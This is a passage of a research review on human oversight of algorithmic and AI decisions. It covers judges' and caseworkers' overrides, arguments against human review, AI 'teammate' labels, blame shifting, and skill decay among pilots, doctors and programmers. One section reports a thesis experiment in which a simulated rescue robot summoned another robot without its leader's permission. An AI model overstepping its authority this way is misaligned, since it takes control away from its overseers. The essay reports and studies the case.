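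Overrides can also depend on who will get the blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This is consistent with judges feeling safer about a release that an algorithm has recommended. Overrides can be unfair as well. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites studies in which overrides more often favoured white defendants.

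Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than their software when it produced faulty risk scores. The workers decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a score from 1 to 20. For some time after the score was introduced in 2016, a fault fed wrong data into the calculation, often zeros in place of real entries. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

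Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the fault had understated and about 30% of the rest. Over half of the investigated calls in the understated group led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. The workers also overrode some overstated scores. They needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call with a very high score, yet they investigated only 57% of the calls that the fault had wrongly put in this group.

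De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still see the original records and had learned to do the job without a score. The workers may not have noticed the software's errors, but if they judged each call partly from the records, their decisions would still have followed the correct data. The study does not show that they would improve on a correctly calculated score, because most of its comparisons use the recalculated score as the standard.

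### The argument for removing the human

The evidence on judges supports a more general argument against human review. When a person and a machine disagree in a yes-or-no case, exactly one of them is right, so whichever is more accurate overall is right in most of the disagreements. If the machine is more accurate and its reviewer can't tell which disagreements it gets wrong, she lowers accuracy by overriding it. If she realises this and stops overriding it, her review takes time and changes nothing, so on this view she should stop reviewing individual cases.

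Machines are often more accurate than people. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. Some evidence suggests that machines can also be fairer. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024) found that a neural network assessed Danish college applicants with more equal accuracy across social groups than the current admission criteria did.

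The weak point is the assumption that the reviewer can't pick out the exceptions. She may be able to if she has information the machine lacks, recognises the kinds of cases it handles badly, or notices that it has broken down. Another objection doesn't depend on accuracy.

#### Private information

A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking a drug that the records still list. In Nalisnick and colleagues' analysis, a case should go to the person if

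P(the person is right | x) > the machine's probability for its best answer,

where x is the recorded data. If the machine is 80% sure of its best answer and the doctor is right about 90% of patients with similar records, the doctor should decide. No improvement in how the machine processes x can make up for a fact that x leaves out.

But people also see a lot that is irrelevant, and the bail judges show how easily people mistake it for useful information. The reply is convincing only for someone whose overrides turn out to be right. It also gets weaker if employers ask people to record the facts behind their overrides, because the useful facts can then be added to the machine's data.

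#### Unusual cases

As with the foreign-currency expense claims, a machine's errors may be concentrated in a few kinds of cases, often rare ones. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) gives the example of software trained on X-rays from patients of mixed ages, which can fail badly on children's wrists because the bones are still growing.

The reviewer in the first example would help if she reviewed only such cases. She improves the result whenever the machine's accuracy on the cases she reviews is below 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases are unusual and the machine gets 30 of those right. If she reviews only these 50, she corrects 12 of the 20 errors and spoils three correct answers, which raises the total correct from 950 to 959. With the same skill, she lowered it to 885 when she reviewed all 1,000.

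Leaving unusual cases to a doctor requires a way to recognise them. Toma and Yusupov propose separate software that flags patients who differ from those in the training data. They also argue, correctly, that statistics about a population can't provide certainty about one patient. But a doctor can't provide it either. She should decide the unusual cases only if she judges them more accurately than the machine does, and experience with common cases doesn't guarantee that.

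#### Machines that fail together

A person's mistake usually affects one case, whereas a software fault can affect thousands, as the Allegheny scores show. Adding a second AI system to check the first may not solve the problem, since *AutoAnalysis* warns that even models from different families may make similar errors. A person who works from separate information is less likely to fail at the same time as the AI.

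The possibility of a fault is a better reason to have people monitor the system than to have them review every case. Suppose a fault cuts the machine's accuracy to 70% for a day. The same reviewer then corrects 180 errors per 1,000 cases and spoils 70 correct answers, a net gain of 110 correct answers. On a normal day, her changes cause a net loss of 65. Reviewing every case would be worthwhile only if more than 37% of days were this bad, unless mistakes on those days did more harm. It would be better to have her check a sample each day and take over when she finds too many errors.

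#### A right to a human decision

Some objections to automated decisions would remain even if the machine were always accurate. When Goulas and colleagues invited the teachers to comment, about three quarters of those with reservations about AI grading raised moral concerns rather than technical ones. One asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. A more accurate score wouldn't answer that question, because the teacher is asking whether the score should decide the outcome. Judges face a similar question in sentencing, since they also consider what punishment a crime deserves.

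A person facing jail may also claim a right to a decision by someone who can listen to her, give reasons and answer for the outcome, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Evidence about accuracy can't refute this claim, but it can show how many more wrong decisions would result from honouring it. In the first example, there would be 65 more per 1,000, some of them affecting people who would rather have had the machine. If human decisions were offered only on request, one person in ten asked and their cases were typical, there would be about six or seven more. A reviewer who approved whatever the machine proposed would add no wrong decisions, but she wouldn't satisfy the claim, because no human would have considered the person's case.

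## Does treating the machine as a teammate shift authority and blame?

A reviewer who approves whatever a machine proposes may still be held responsible for the result. Some companies and researchers now present the machine as a colleague, which could lead people to defer to it more or to share the blame with it when something goes wrong. In many experiments on this, people report how they feel about such a colleague, but fewer experiments record what people do when they work with one.

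### Calling it a teammate

*What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, 2026) compared the labels "teammate", "support" and "tool" for an AI system. The researchers first surveyed 751 US employees who used AI at least once a week. Employees who saw their AI system as a teammate tended to credit it with more agency, meaning the ability to plan and pursue goals. Those who saw more agency in it found it more useful. The survey can't show which of these opinions came first.

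In two later experiments, students read about a newcomer joining their team. In the first, with 485 students, an AI labelled a "teammate" scored 4.68 out of 7 for agency and an AI labelled a "support" scored 4.35, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). The label made no difference when the newcomer was human.

The second experiment, with 505 students, compared the labels "teammate" and "tool". "Teammate" made the system seem to have more agency, which raised students' intention to use it by 0.13 points, but the label otherwise lowered their intention by 0.35 points. Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that an AI "teammate" may make people fear for their jobs, and they think "support" or "assistant" may suit today's systems better.

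These results all record the students' opinions. The students never worked with an AI system, so the results don't show whether they would have overridden a "tool" more readily than a "teammate".

People may also ignore the label. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, asked about 150 people to imagine a working day with an AI system described as either a tool or a teammate. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), the two groups gave it average ratings of 28 and 31, which did not differ significantly. People who did see it as a teammate reported much more team cohesion. But the questionnaires on teammate perception and cohesion overlap, since one covers whether the person and the AI form a social unit and the other covers whether they have a good relationship.

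What the machine does seems to affect people's perceptions of the team more than its label does, up to a point. In the experiment *Is it me or is it us*, people felt more like a team with a partially autonomous agent than with one that had no autonomy, but high autonomy did not increase that feeling further.

### Influence without acceptance

Experiments that record behaviour give a more complicated picture. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2019 study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both do better if they cooperate. Participants played against a person or a bot, and the researchers told some of them truthfully which it was and lied to others. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants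 knew they were bots. In this study, then, the machine had less influence on people who knew what it was.

A machine can also influence people who don't accept it as a teammate. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (2024), teams picked up words that an AI assistant had introduced, including words that had little to do with the task, even when they recognised that the assistant was unhelpful, didn't trust it and didn't consider it a real member of the team. Teams can use an assistant's words without following its advice, but this assistant also affected what they discussed. Such an assistant may therefore partly shape a team's discussion even if the leader discounts everything it recommends.

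In *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence*, Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues (2023) increased or decreased AI teammates' influence over the team's shared resources as the work went on. People's own performance could stop improving when the AI gained influence, and could improve more when it lost influence. This may be partly because people who control fewer resources have fewer chances to do well with them.

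The same experiment also collected participants' opinions, which didn't consistently match their measured performance. People reported a heavier mental workload with a highly influential AI, but their acceptance of it depended on whether it used the resources to help them reach their personal goals. A team could therefore be content with an AI teammate that makes its human members perform worse.

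Treating AI agents somewhat like people can still help the people who lead them. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had people lead AI agents in solving problems, and also randomly assigned them to lead several human teams. People who got good results from the agents tended to improve the human teams as well. Successful leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and took more turns in conversation. Asking questions can bring out information that an agent left out of its summary, though the experiment measured how well the teams solved problems and not whether leaders caught the agents' errors.

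### A robot that stops asking

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that few experiments delegate decisions to a machine. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, studied what happens when an agent exceeds its authority. Thirty participants each led two robots in a simulated search for disaster victims. HelperBot followed orders, while RescueBot explored by itself but had to ask the leader before getting help from HelperBot. About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot summoned HelperBot without asking.

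RescueBot then sent every participant a message promising to do better, and for half of them it also switched to a lower level of automation. Before the switch, it announced that it would rescue a victim and asked only whether to do so alone or with help. Afterwards, it recommended a rescue and let the leader choose to continue searching instead. These leaders also got a "Disallow" button that stopped RescueBot from requesting HelperBot for joint work.

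Kroon measured trust with a questionnaire before the violation, just after it and at the end.

| Average trust score | Before | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and lower automation | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Neither approach restored trust, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Every participant experienced the violation, so there was no comparison group to show whether it lowered trust. Trust may have fallen instead because the simulation became much slower during the mission, which several participants complained about.

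Of the 15 leaders who had the button, nine used it to stop the robots from working together and six never used it. Five of the nine had lifted their ban by the end. The participants came from Kroon's own social network, and all 30 preferred democratic leadership, so a stricter group might have kept the ban in place.

Some leaders also misjudged how much control they had. One, whom RescueBot had bypassed, wrote that the robots had acted "100% on my decisions". Another felt that control "could be taken from me at any time" because the robots might fall silent. Kroon checked the logs of participants who complained of silence and found that they had missed a question in the chat. The robot was probably silent because it was waiting for their answer, so the second leader may have had more control than they realised.

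### Would a second person help?

If one person overlooks a machine's error, a colleague might catch it. Skitka tested this in the second experiment with the automated flight aid, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. Both crew members were responsible for monitoring the instruments. The pilot also steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot did multiplication problems to simulate other duties.

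The crews made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). If two people each miss 31% of the events that the aid doesn't announce, the average in this experiment, and their misses are independent, both miss the same event only

0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 10%

of the time. An improvement that large would very probably have shown up with 48 crews. Training about the two kinds of error did reduce the number of wrong instructions that students followed, but a second person didn't.

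The crew members' misses were evidently not independent. Both had other work to do, and when the aid they shared gave no alert, both had reason to think nothing was wrong. People also tend to make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call "social loafing". In a 1989 experiment that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Sharing a task with a machine may have a similar effect. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors.

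A co-pilot may also notice a problem and say nothing. Skitka's experiment couldn't detect this, because only the pilot's button presses counted. But research on airline crews shows that junior members often hesitate to challenge a captain. In a 1971 simulator study, captains pretended to become incapacitated during the approach to landing, and about a quarter of the flights hit the ground because the first officer didn't take over in time. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 airline accidents involving crew errors and found that in 31 of them, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake.

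A first officer who stays silent and a supervisor who accepts a machine's bad advice can cause the same accident for different reasons. The first officer has less formal authority than the captain and may fear for their career, whereas the supervisor has authority over the machine and can't offend it. Teaching the supervisor to speak up would do little if she hasn't noticed the error or has nothing to compare the advice with.

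Deference to a computer can combine with deference to rank. Once a captain has accepted a computer's recommendation, a first officer who doubts the computer has to contradict the captain too. Adding people to a human-AI team may therefore make it harder to override the computer, unless the junior member can speak before the senior one takes a position.

### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident despite having barely controlled the system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the companies behind it.

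One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve was shut, and much of the blame fell on them.

Case studies like this can show that blame was misplaced, but not how often that happens. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question, involving 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake but did not establish which member had caused it. Participants rated how responsible the employee was on a scale from 0 to 100. Some imagined that they were the employee,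 and others judged someone else.

| Mistake | Who was judged | With an AI system | With a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (experiment 1) | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client data (2) | Another person | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Filing error (2) | Another person | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Unaffordable loans (3) | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination (4) | Another person | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discrimination (4) | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |

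In every comparison, the employee got more responsibility when paired with AI, whether the mistake was serious or minor. This is surprising because people usually avoid blaming themselves, and because earlier studies found them quick to blame AI. Nyilasy and colleagues think the results differ because those studies mostly treated the person and the machine as acting separately, while theirs made them partners.

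Their explanation is that people blame whoever seems free to choose. In the second experiment, participants also divided 100 points of autonomy between the two team members. They gave the employee about 71 when the partner was an AI system and 53 when it was a colleague. Statistically, this difference in autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 extra points of responsibility. Participants also saw the AI as having less of a mind than a colleague, but that didn't predict how they assigned responsibility.

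If this is right, calling an AI system a "teammate" could shift some blame back to it, because the label makes it seem more able to pursue its own goals. Nobody appears to have tested this, but Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if the AI had broad delegated authority or if rules tightly constrained the employee.

These experiments support part of Elish's idea by showing that people shift responsibility from the machine to the person working with it. But participants could not use the sliders to blame the bank's managers or the company that built the software, so the experiments don't test Elish's main concern, that operators take the blame for such organisations.

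The sliders also make the result hard to interpret because, in the last three experiments, every point that the partner didn't get went to the employee. Participants may have given more points to employees who worked with AI only because they thought a computer program can't be responsible in the way a colleague can, not because they thought worse of those employees. That is a reasonable view. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that an even split would have been the right answer because nothing in the scenarios incriminated either side. Their argument is convincing when both sides are people, but less so when one is a program that can't be held responsible.

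Participants also only said how they judged invented cases in a single industry, and the researchers didn't register their plans in advance. People might assign blame quite differently when a real colleague may lose her job.

### Answering for more, deciding less

Onlookers can easily see who has the right to decide, but not how much time that person had, what the machine left out of its summary or how often the person could have found an error. In Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments, people rated the employee as far more autonomous than the AI, even though the scenarios didn't describe how the two had reached their decisions. If people infer control from someone's role, effective authority can move to the machine while the person is blamed as much as before, or even more.

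Suppose a loan officer decides 40 applications a day. She examines each one and gets 5% wrong, so she answers for two errors a day. The bank then gives her an AI system that proposes 400 decisions a day, of which 2% are wrong. She still has time to examine only 40, and approves the other 360 unread. Those contain

360 × 0.02 ≈ 7

errors. Even if she corrects every mistake in the cases she examines, she now answers for more than three times as many errors as before. Yet her share of the decisions has fallen from all of them to one in ten.

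The bank's customers are better off because the error rate has dropped from 5% to about 2%, but the arrangement is unfair to the loan officer. She could refuse to approve cases she hasn't read, but then she would process only a tenth of the cases her employer expects. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, can ask for further checks, and has real power to override the recommendation or escalate it. The loan officer's approval meets that standard for 40 cases a day and is a formality for the rest.

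Nyilasy and colleagues point out that holding the loan officer responsible can prevent a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for what a machine did. A sense of responsibility may also make people more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though the researchers' attempts to impose accountability had no significant effect. But however careful the loan officer is, she doesn't have time to read 360 more applications.

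Blaming the loan officer can also leave the cause of the errors in place, a danger that Nyilasy and colleagues describe as distorted learning from failures. If the AI system wrongly proposes rejecting applicants from one neighbourhood and the bank responds by disciplining her, her replacement will receive the same proposals.

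## Do people lose the skills they need to take over?

Even with plenty of time, a loan officer can't correct an AI system's mistakes unless she knows how to assess an application herself. She may have forgotten how if the system has done it for years, and a colleague who joined after the system arrived may never have learned.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation could cause this problem, mainly in process industries such as chemical production, with some examples from aircraft. Designers tend to see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks they can't automate, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

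Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Timing and fine control deteriorate without practice, so experts who have spent years only monitoring the plant may perform like beginners. They then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustments. They also need more skill than they used to need on an ordinary shift, because they take over when something is already wrong.

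An operator who has to take over also needs to know how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that people recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they acquire it only by acting and seeing the results. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems of her day, and she reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. If that concern was right, a plant could run well for years after automation and have problems only when its older staff retired.

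Watching the machine doesn't replace practice. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also have to check the computer's decisions, even though the company uses the computer because it makes those decisions better than they do. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, since its operators get the least practice at work.

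She offered little data on how quickly skills fade, or which ones fade first. Later researchers have tried to measure this, with mixed results.

### Forgetting, never learning and losing track

People may be unable to take over from a machine for three reasons. The first is skill decay, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, which usually takes months or years. The second is that people who learn a job with the machine's help may never acquire the skill, and their performance won't decline in a way that shows it's missing. The third is loss of situation awareness, which can happen within minutes even to a person with excellent skills. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over has no time for this, which may be one reason why people often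 recover less well from failures when the degree of automation is high.

Each loss needs its own remedy. Refresher practice helps someone who has forgotten a skill, but a newcomer still has to learn it. A pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's position needs current information, which neither kind of training provides.

### Airline pilots

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their "hand-eye" skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, but became significantly worse at mental tasks, such as recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was.

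Today's airline pilots fly constantly, but with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. Most flew well by hand, even without the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, though only two of the 16 ever practised flying this way. During the arrival phase, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than ten knots when flying by hand, against 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

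The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Fifteen tuned the older equipment correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to use it. The more serious errors happened because pilots lost track of where they were and what had to happen next.

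The researchers also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures, then introduced three faults. The pilots nearly always said something was wrong. But when one altimeter lagged, five didn't compare it with the working ones, and 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots triggered it at least four times. So most of them noticed a problem, which is the first step of an override, but then had trouble working out which instrument not to trust.

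Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could only infer that skills had declined. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Differences in practice may also partly explain the contrast between flying and navigating, because 11 pilots sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, while none practised navigating without the computer. The 1971 experiment is better evidence that thinking skills fade faster, because those pilots had stopped practising both kinds of skill.

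Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). They suggest that pilots keep their skills by following what the automation is doing, and lose them by letting their minds drift. However, they measured wandering thoughts and errors in the same simulator sessions, so a distracted pilot could have made mistakes that day without having lost any skill.

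### Endoscopists

In a survey of US health workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians worried that AI would erode their skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma.

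*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had almost 28 years' experience on average. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

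*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The Norwegian team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the percentages in the table can be compared only within each row.

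| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived or left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish before-and-after comparison has several problems, many of which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex but not for the doctors' workload.

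The Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI (25.3%) than they had without it a few months earlier (28.4%), even though a meta-analysis of 20 trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. The team suggests that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already lost skill by using it. A change in patients or workload would explain the figures at least as well.

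A few doctors also account for much of the fall. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen by only about two points. Unusually good results over three months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, even if nothing has changed.

Even if the fall was real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. In the second period, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, and they did about four-fifths as many unaided examinations as before. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to spot an adenoma while still practising that often. They may instead have got used to the software's prompts and searched less actively on days without them. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused.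 Such a habit could harm patients as much as a lost skill would, but it might be quicker to reverse.

The Norwegian study has weaknesses too. Its margin of error is wide enough that the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen from 28% to about 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Beginners would also normally improve over the year and a half between the first and last phases, so "no change" could mean that AI kept them from learning. The study had no group of beginners working without AI to compare them with.

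*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. In the rooms without it, detection did not decline across 2,356 examinations, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

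Sánchez reviewed this question in 2026, found only the Polish study, and rated it an early signal. The other two studies make a general loss of skill less likely. However, none of the three studies assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI, so a real effect in some hospitals remains possible.

### Losses that nobody notices

A doctor whose detection rate fell as much as the Polish average would probably not know it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ = 28.4% to p₂ = 22.4% at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital would need about

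n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 820

examinations by that doctor before the change and another 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 and 34.

Most offices don't measure unaided performance. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) describe the consequences in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a case study of an accounting firm that had relied on its software's automated functions for years. As reliance grew, staff and managers became complacent. Employees paid less attention to what the software was doing, made less effort to maintain their own skills and checked its results less closely. They remained accountable for work they no longer fully understood, and the loss of skill became apparent only when the firm gave up the software. A study of one firm can't show how common this is, but it shows that good routine results can hide such a loss.

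Grades can also hide skill loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored substantially higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so AI may explain only part of the gap.

### Programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested more directly whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use GPT-4o, a chatbot able to write the complete, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

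The group with the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). A difference this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.010). The chatbot didn't make people significantly faster. More than half the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and people with the chatbot scored lower at every level of experience.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the chatbot ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. They also watched screen recordings of the people who had the chatbot and grouped these people by how they used it.

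| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

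These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The difference between the two halves of the experiment is more reliable because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to them at random. But the quiz came straight after a short session, so it didn't measure what programmers would know after months of work with AI. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, whose users don't even have to work out what to ask, but they didn't test this.

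### Doing the work or judging it

Someone who can't do a job may still be able to override a machine that does it, depending largely on whether the work can wait. A clerk who rejects an expense claim needs only to recognise that it is wrong, because a colleague can process it tomorrow. A pilot who switches off the autopilot has to fly the aircraft immediately. Bainbridge similarly distinguished plants that can shut down simply and cheaply, which she thought should do so automatically, from processes that someone has to stabilise. She thought that failures lasting only seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable.

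Shen and Tamkin think that supervising AI in programming depends more on reading code, finding errors in it and understanding the ideas behind the tools it uses than on remembering how to write each line. The largest gap was in finding errors, so the chatbot most hurt a skill that supervisors especially need.

It is less clear whether people can learn to judge work they have never done. Bainbridge's account suggests that they can't, because knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback. The results of the programmers who worked without AI fit this view. However, the two who let the chatbot write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code did better on the quiz than the average person who worked without AI. The lowest scores came from people who had the chatbot do the checking, though those who asked for the most checks may already have been struggling.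 If larger experiments confirm this pattern, novices who want to supervise AI should be more careful about handing over the checking than the writing.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn that, because developers commonly train language models on human feedback, supervisors who have become worse at spotting errors could reinforce those errors in the next model. This is plausible, but their general claim goes further than the evidence on skill. The colonoscopy results are mixed, and no study described here has tracked the same supervisors of AI agents long enough to see whether their judgment declines.

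### How much practice is enough?

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If managers found this laughable, she wrote, they would have to provide simulators. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. She wanted training for extreme situations to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault and because she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

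How often people need to practice depends on the skill. According to Casner and colleagues, hand-eye skills last well with occasional practice once people have learned them thoroughly, while thinking skills need more frequent practice however well people learned them. The US pilot rules they describe fit this pattern. A pilot flying by sight without passengers may go almost two years without practice, whereas the limit for flying on instruments is six months. These limits are minimum standards, and skills can fade sooner, as they did for the 1971 pilots, who had lost some of theirs after four months.

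Other kinds of work need different intervals between practice sessions. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, points out that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks that they may never perform outside training. None of the studies described here establishes an interval for people who supervise AI.

Practice also has to exercise the skill that the machine has taken over. Many airlines let pilots switch off the autopilot occasionally, but most of the pilots who did so left the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to maintain their scanning skills, because the flight director still calculates which control movements to make. They recommend some practice without the flight director, and more frequent practice at navigating and diagnosing faults, possibly on computer-based simulators. Pilots whose airline training had included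 dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the experiment than those whose training hadn't. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

A cheaper option is for pilots to follow the automation more actively, for example by checking the flight computer's results with their own rough calculations. Airlines already expect this, but Casner and colleagues doubt that pilots can get much better at it, because people struggle to stay focused on a system that rarely fails.

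Hospitals could schedule days without AI. The colonoscopy studies give little guidance on whether this works, because the Polish doctors had many such days and their unaided results still got worse. Unaided days also have a cost for patients. In a cluster-randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, detection rose by four percentage points where AI was introduced, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. If AI adds four points, switching it off one day in ten lowers average detection by 0.4 points. Suppose those days fully prevented a loss of six points in unaided skill, as large as the Polish one. If the skill mattered only when the software was out of order, they would be worth their cost only if that happened on more than

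0.4 / 6 ≈ 7%

of days, or about one in 15. Few hospitals would keep software that unreliable. The case for practising on patients therefore depends mostly on whether it helps doctors catch what the AI misses on ordinary days, which none of these studies measured. Simulators and stored images avoid the cost to patients.

Some people want to keep practicing their skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. But in Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next run, after explicit warnings. The researchers solved this by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. An employer who schedules practice without AI may have to check that people aren't using it.

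## What happens in accidents and everyday use?

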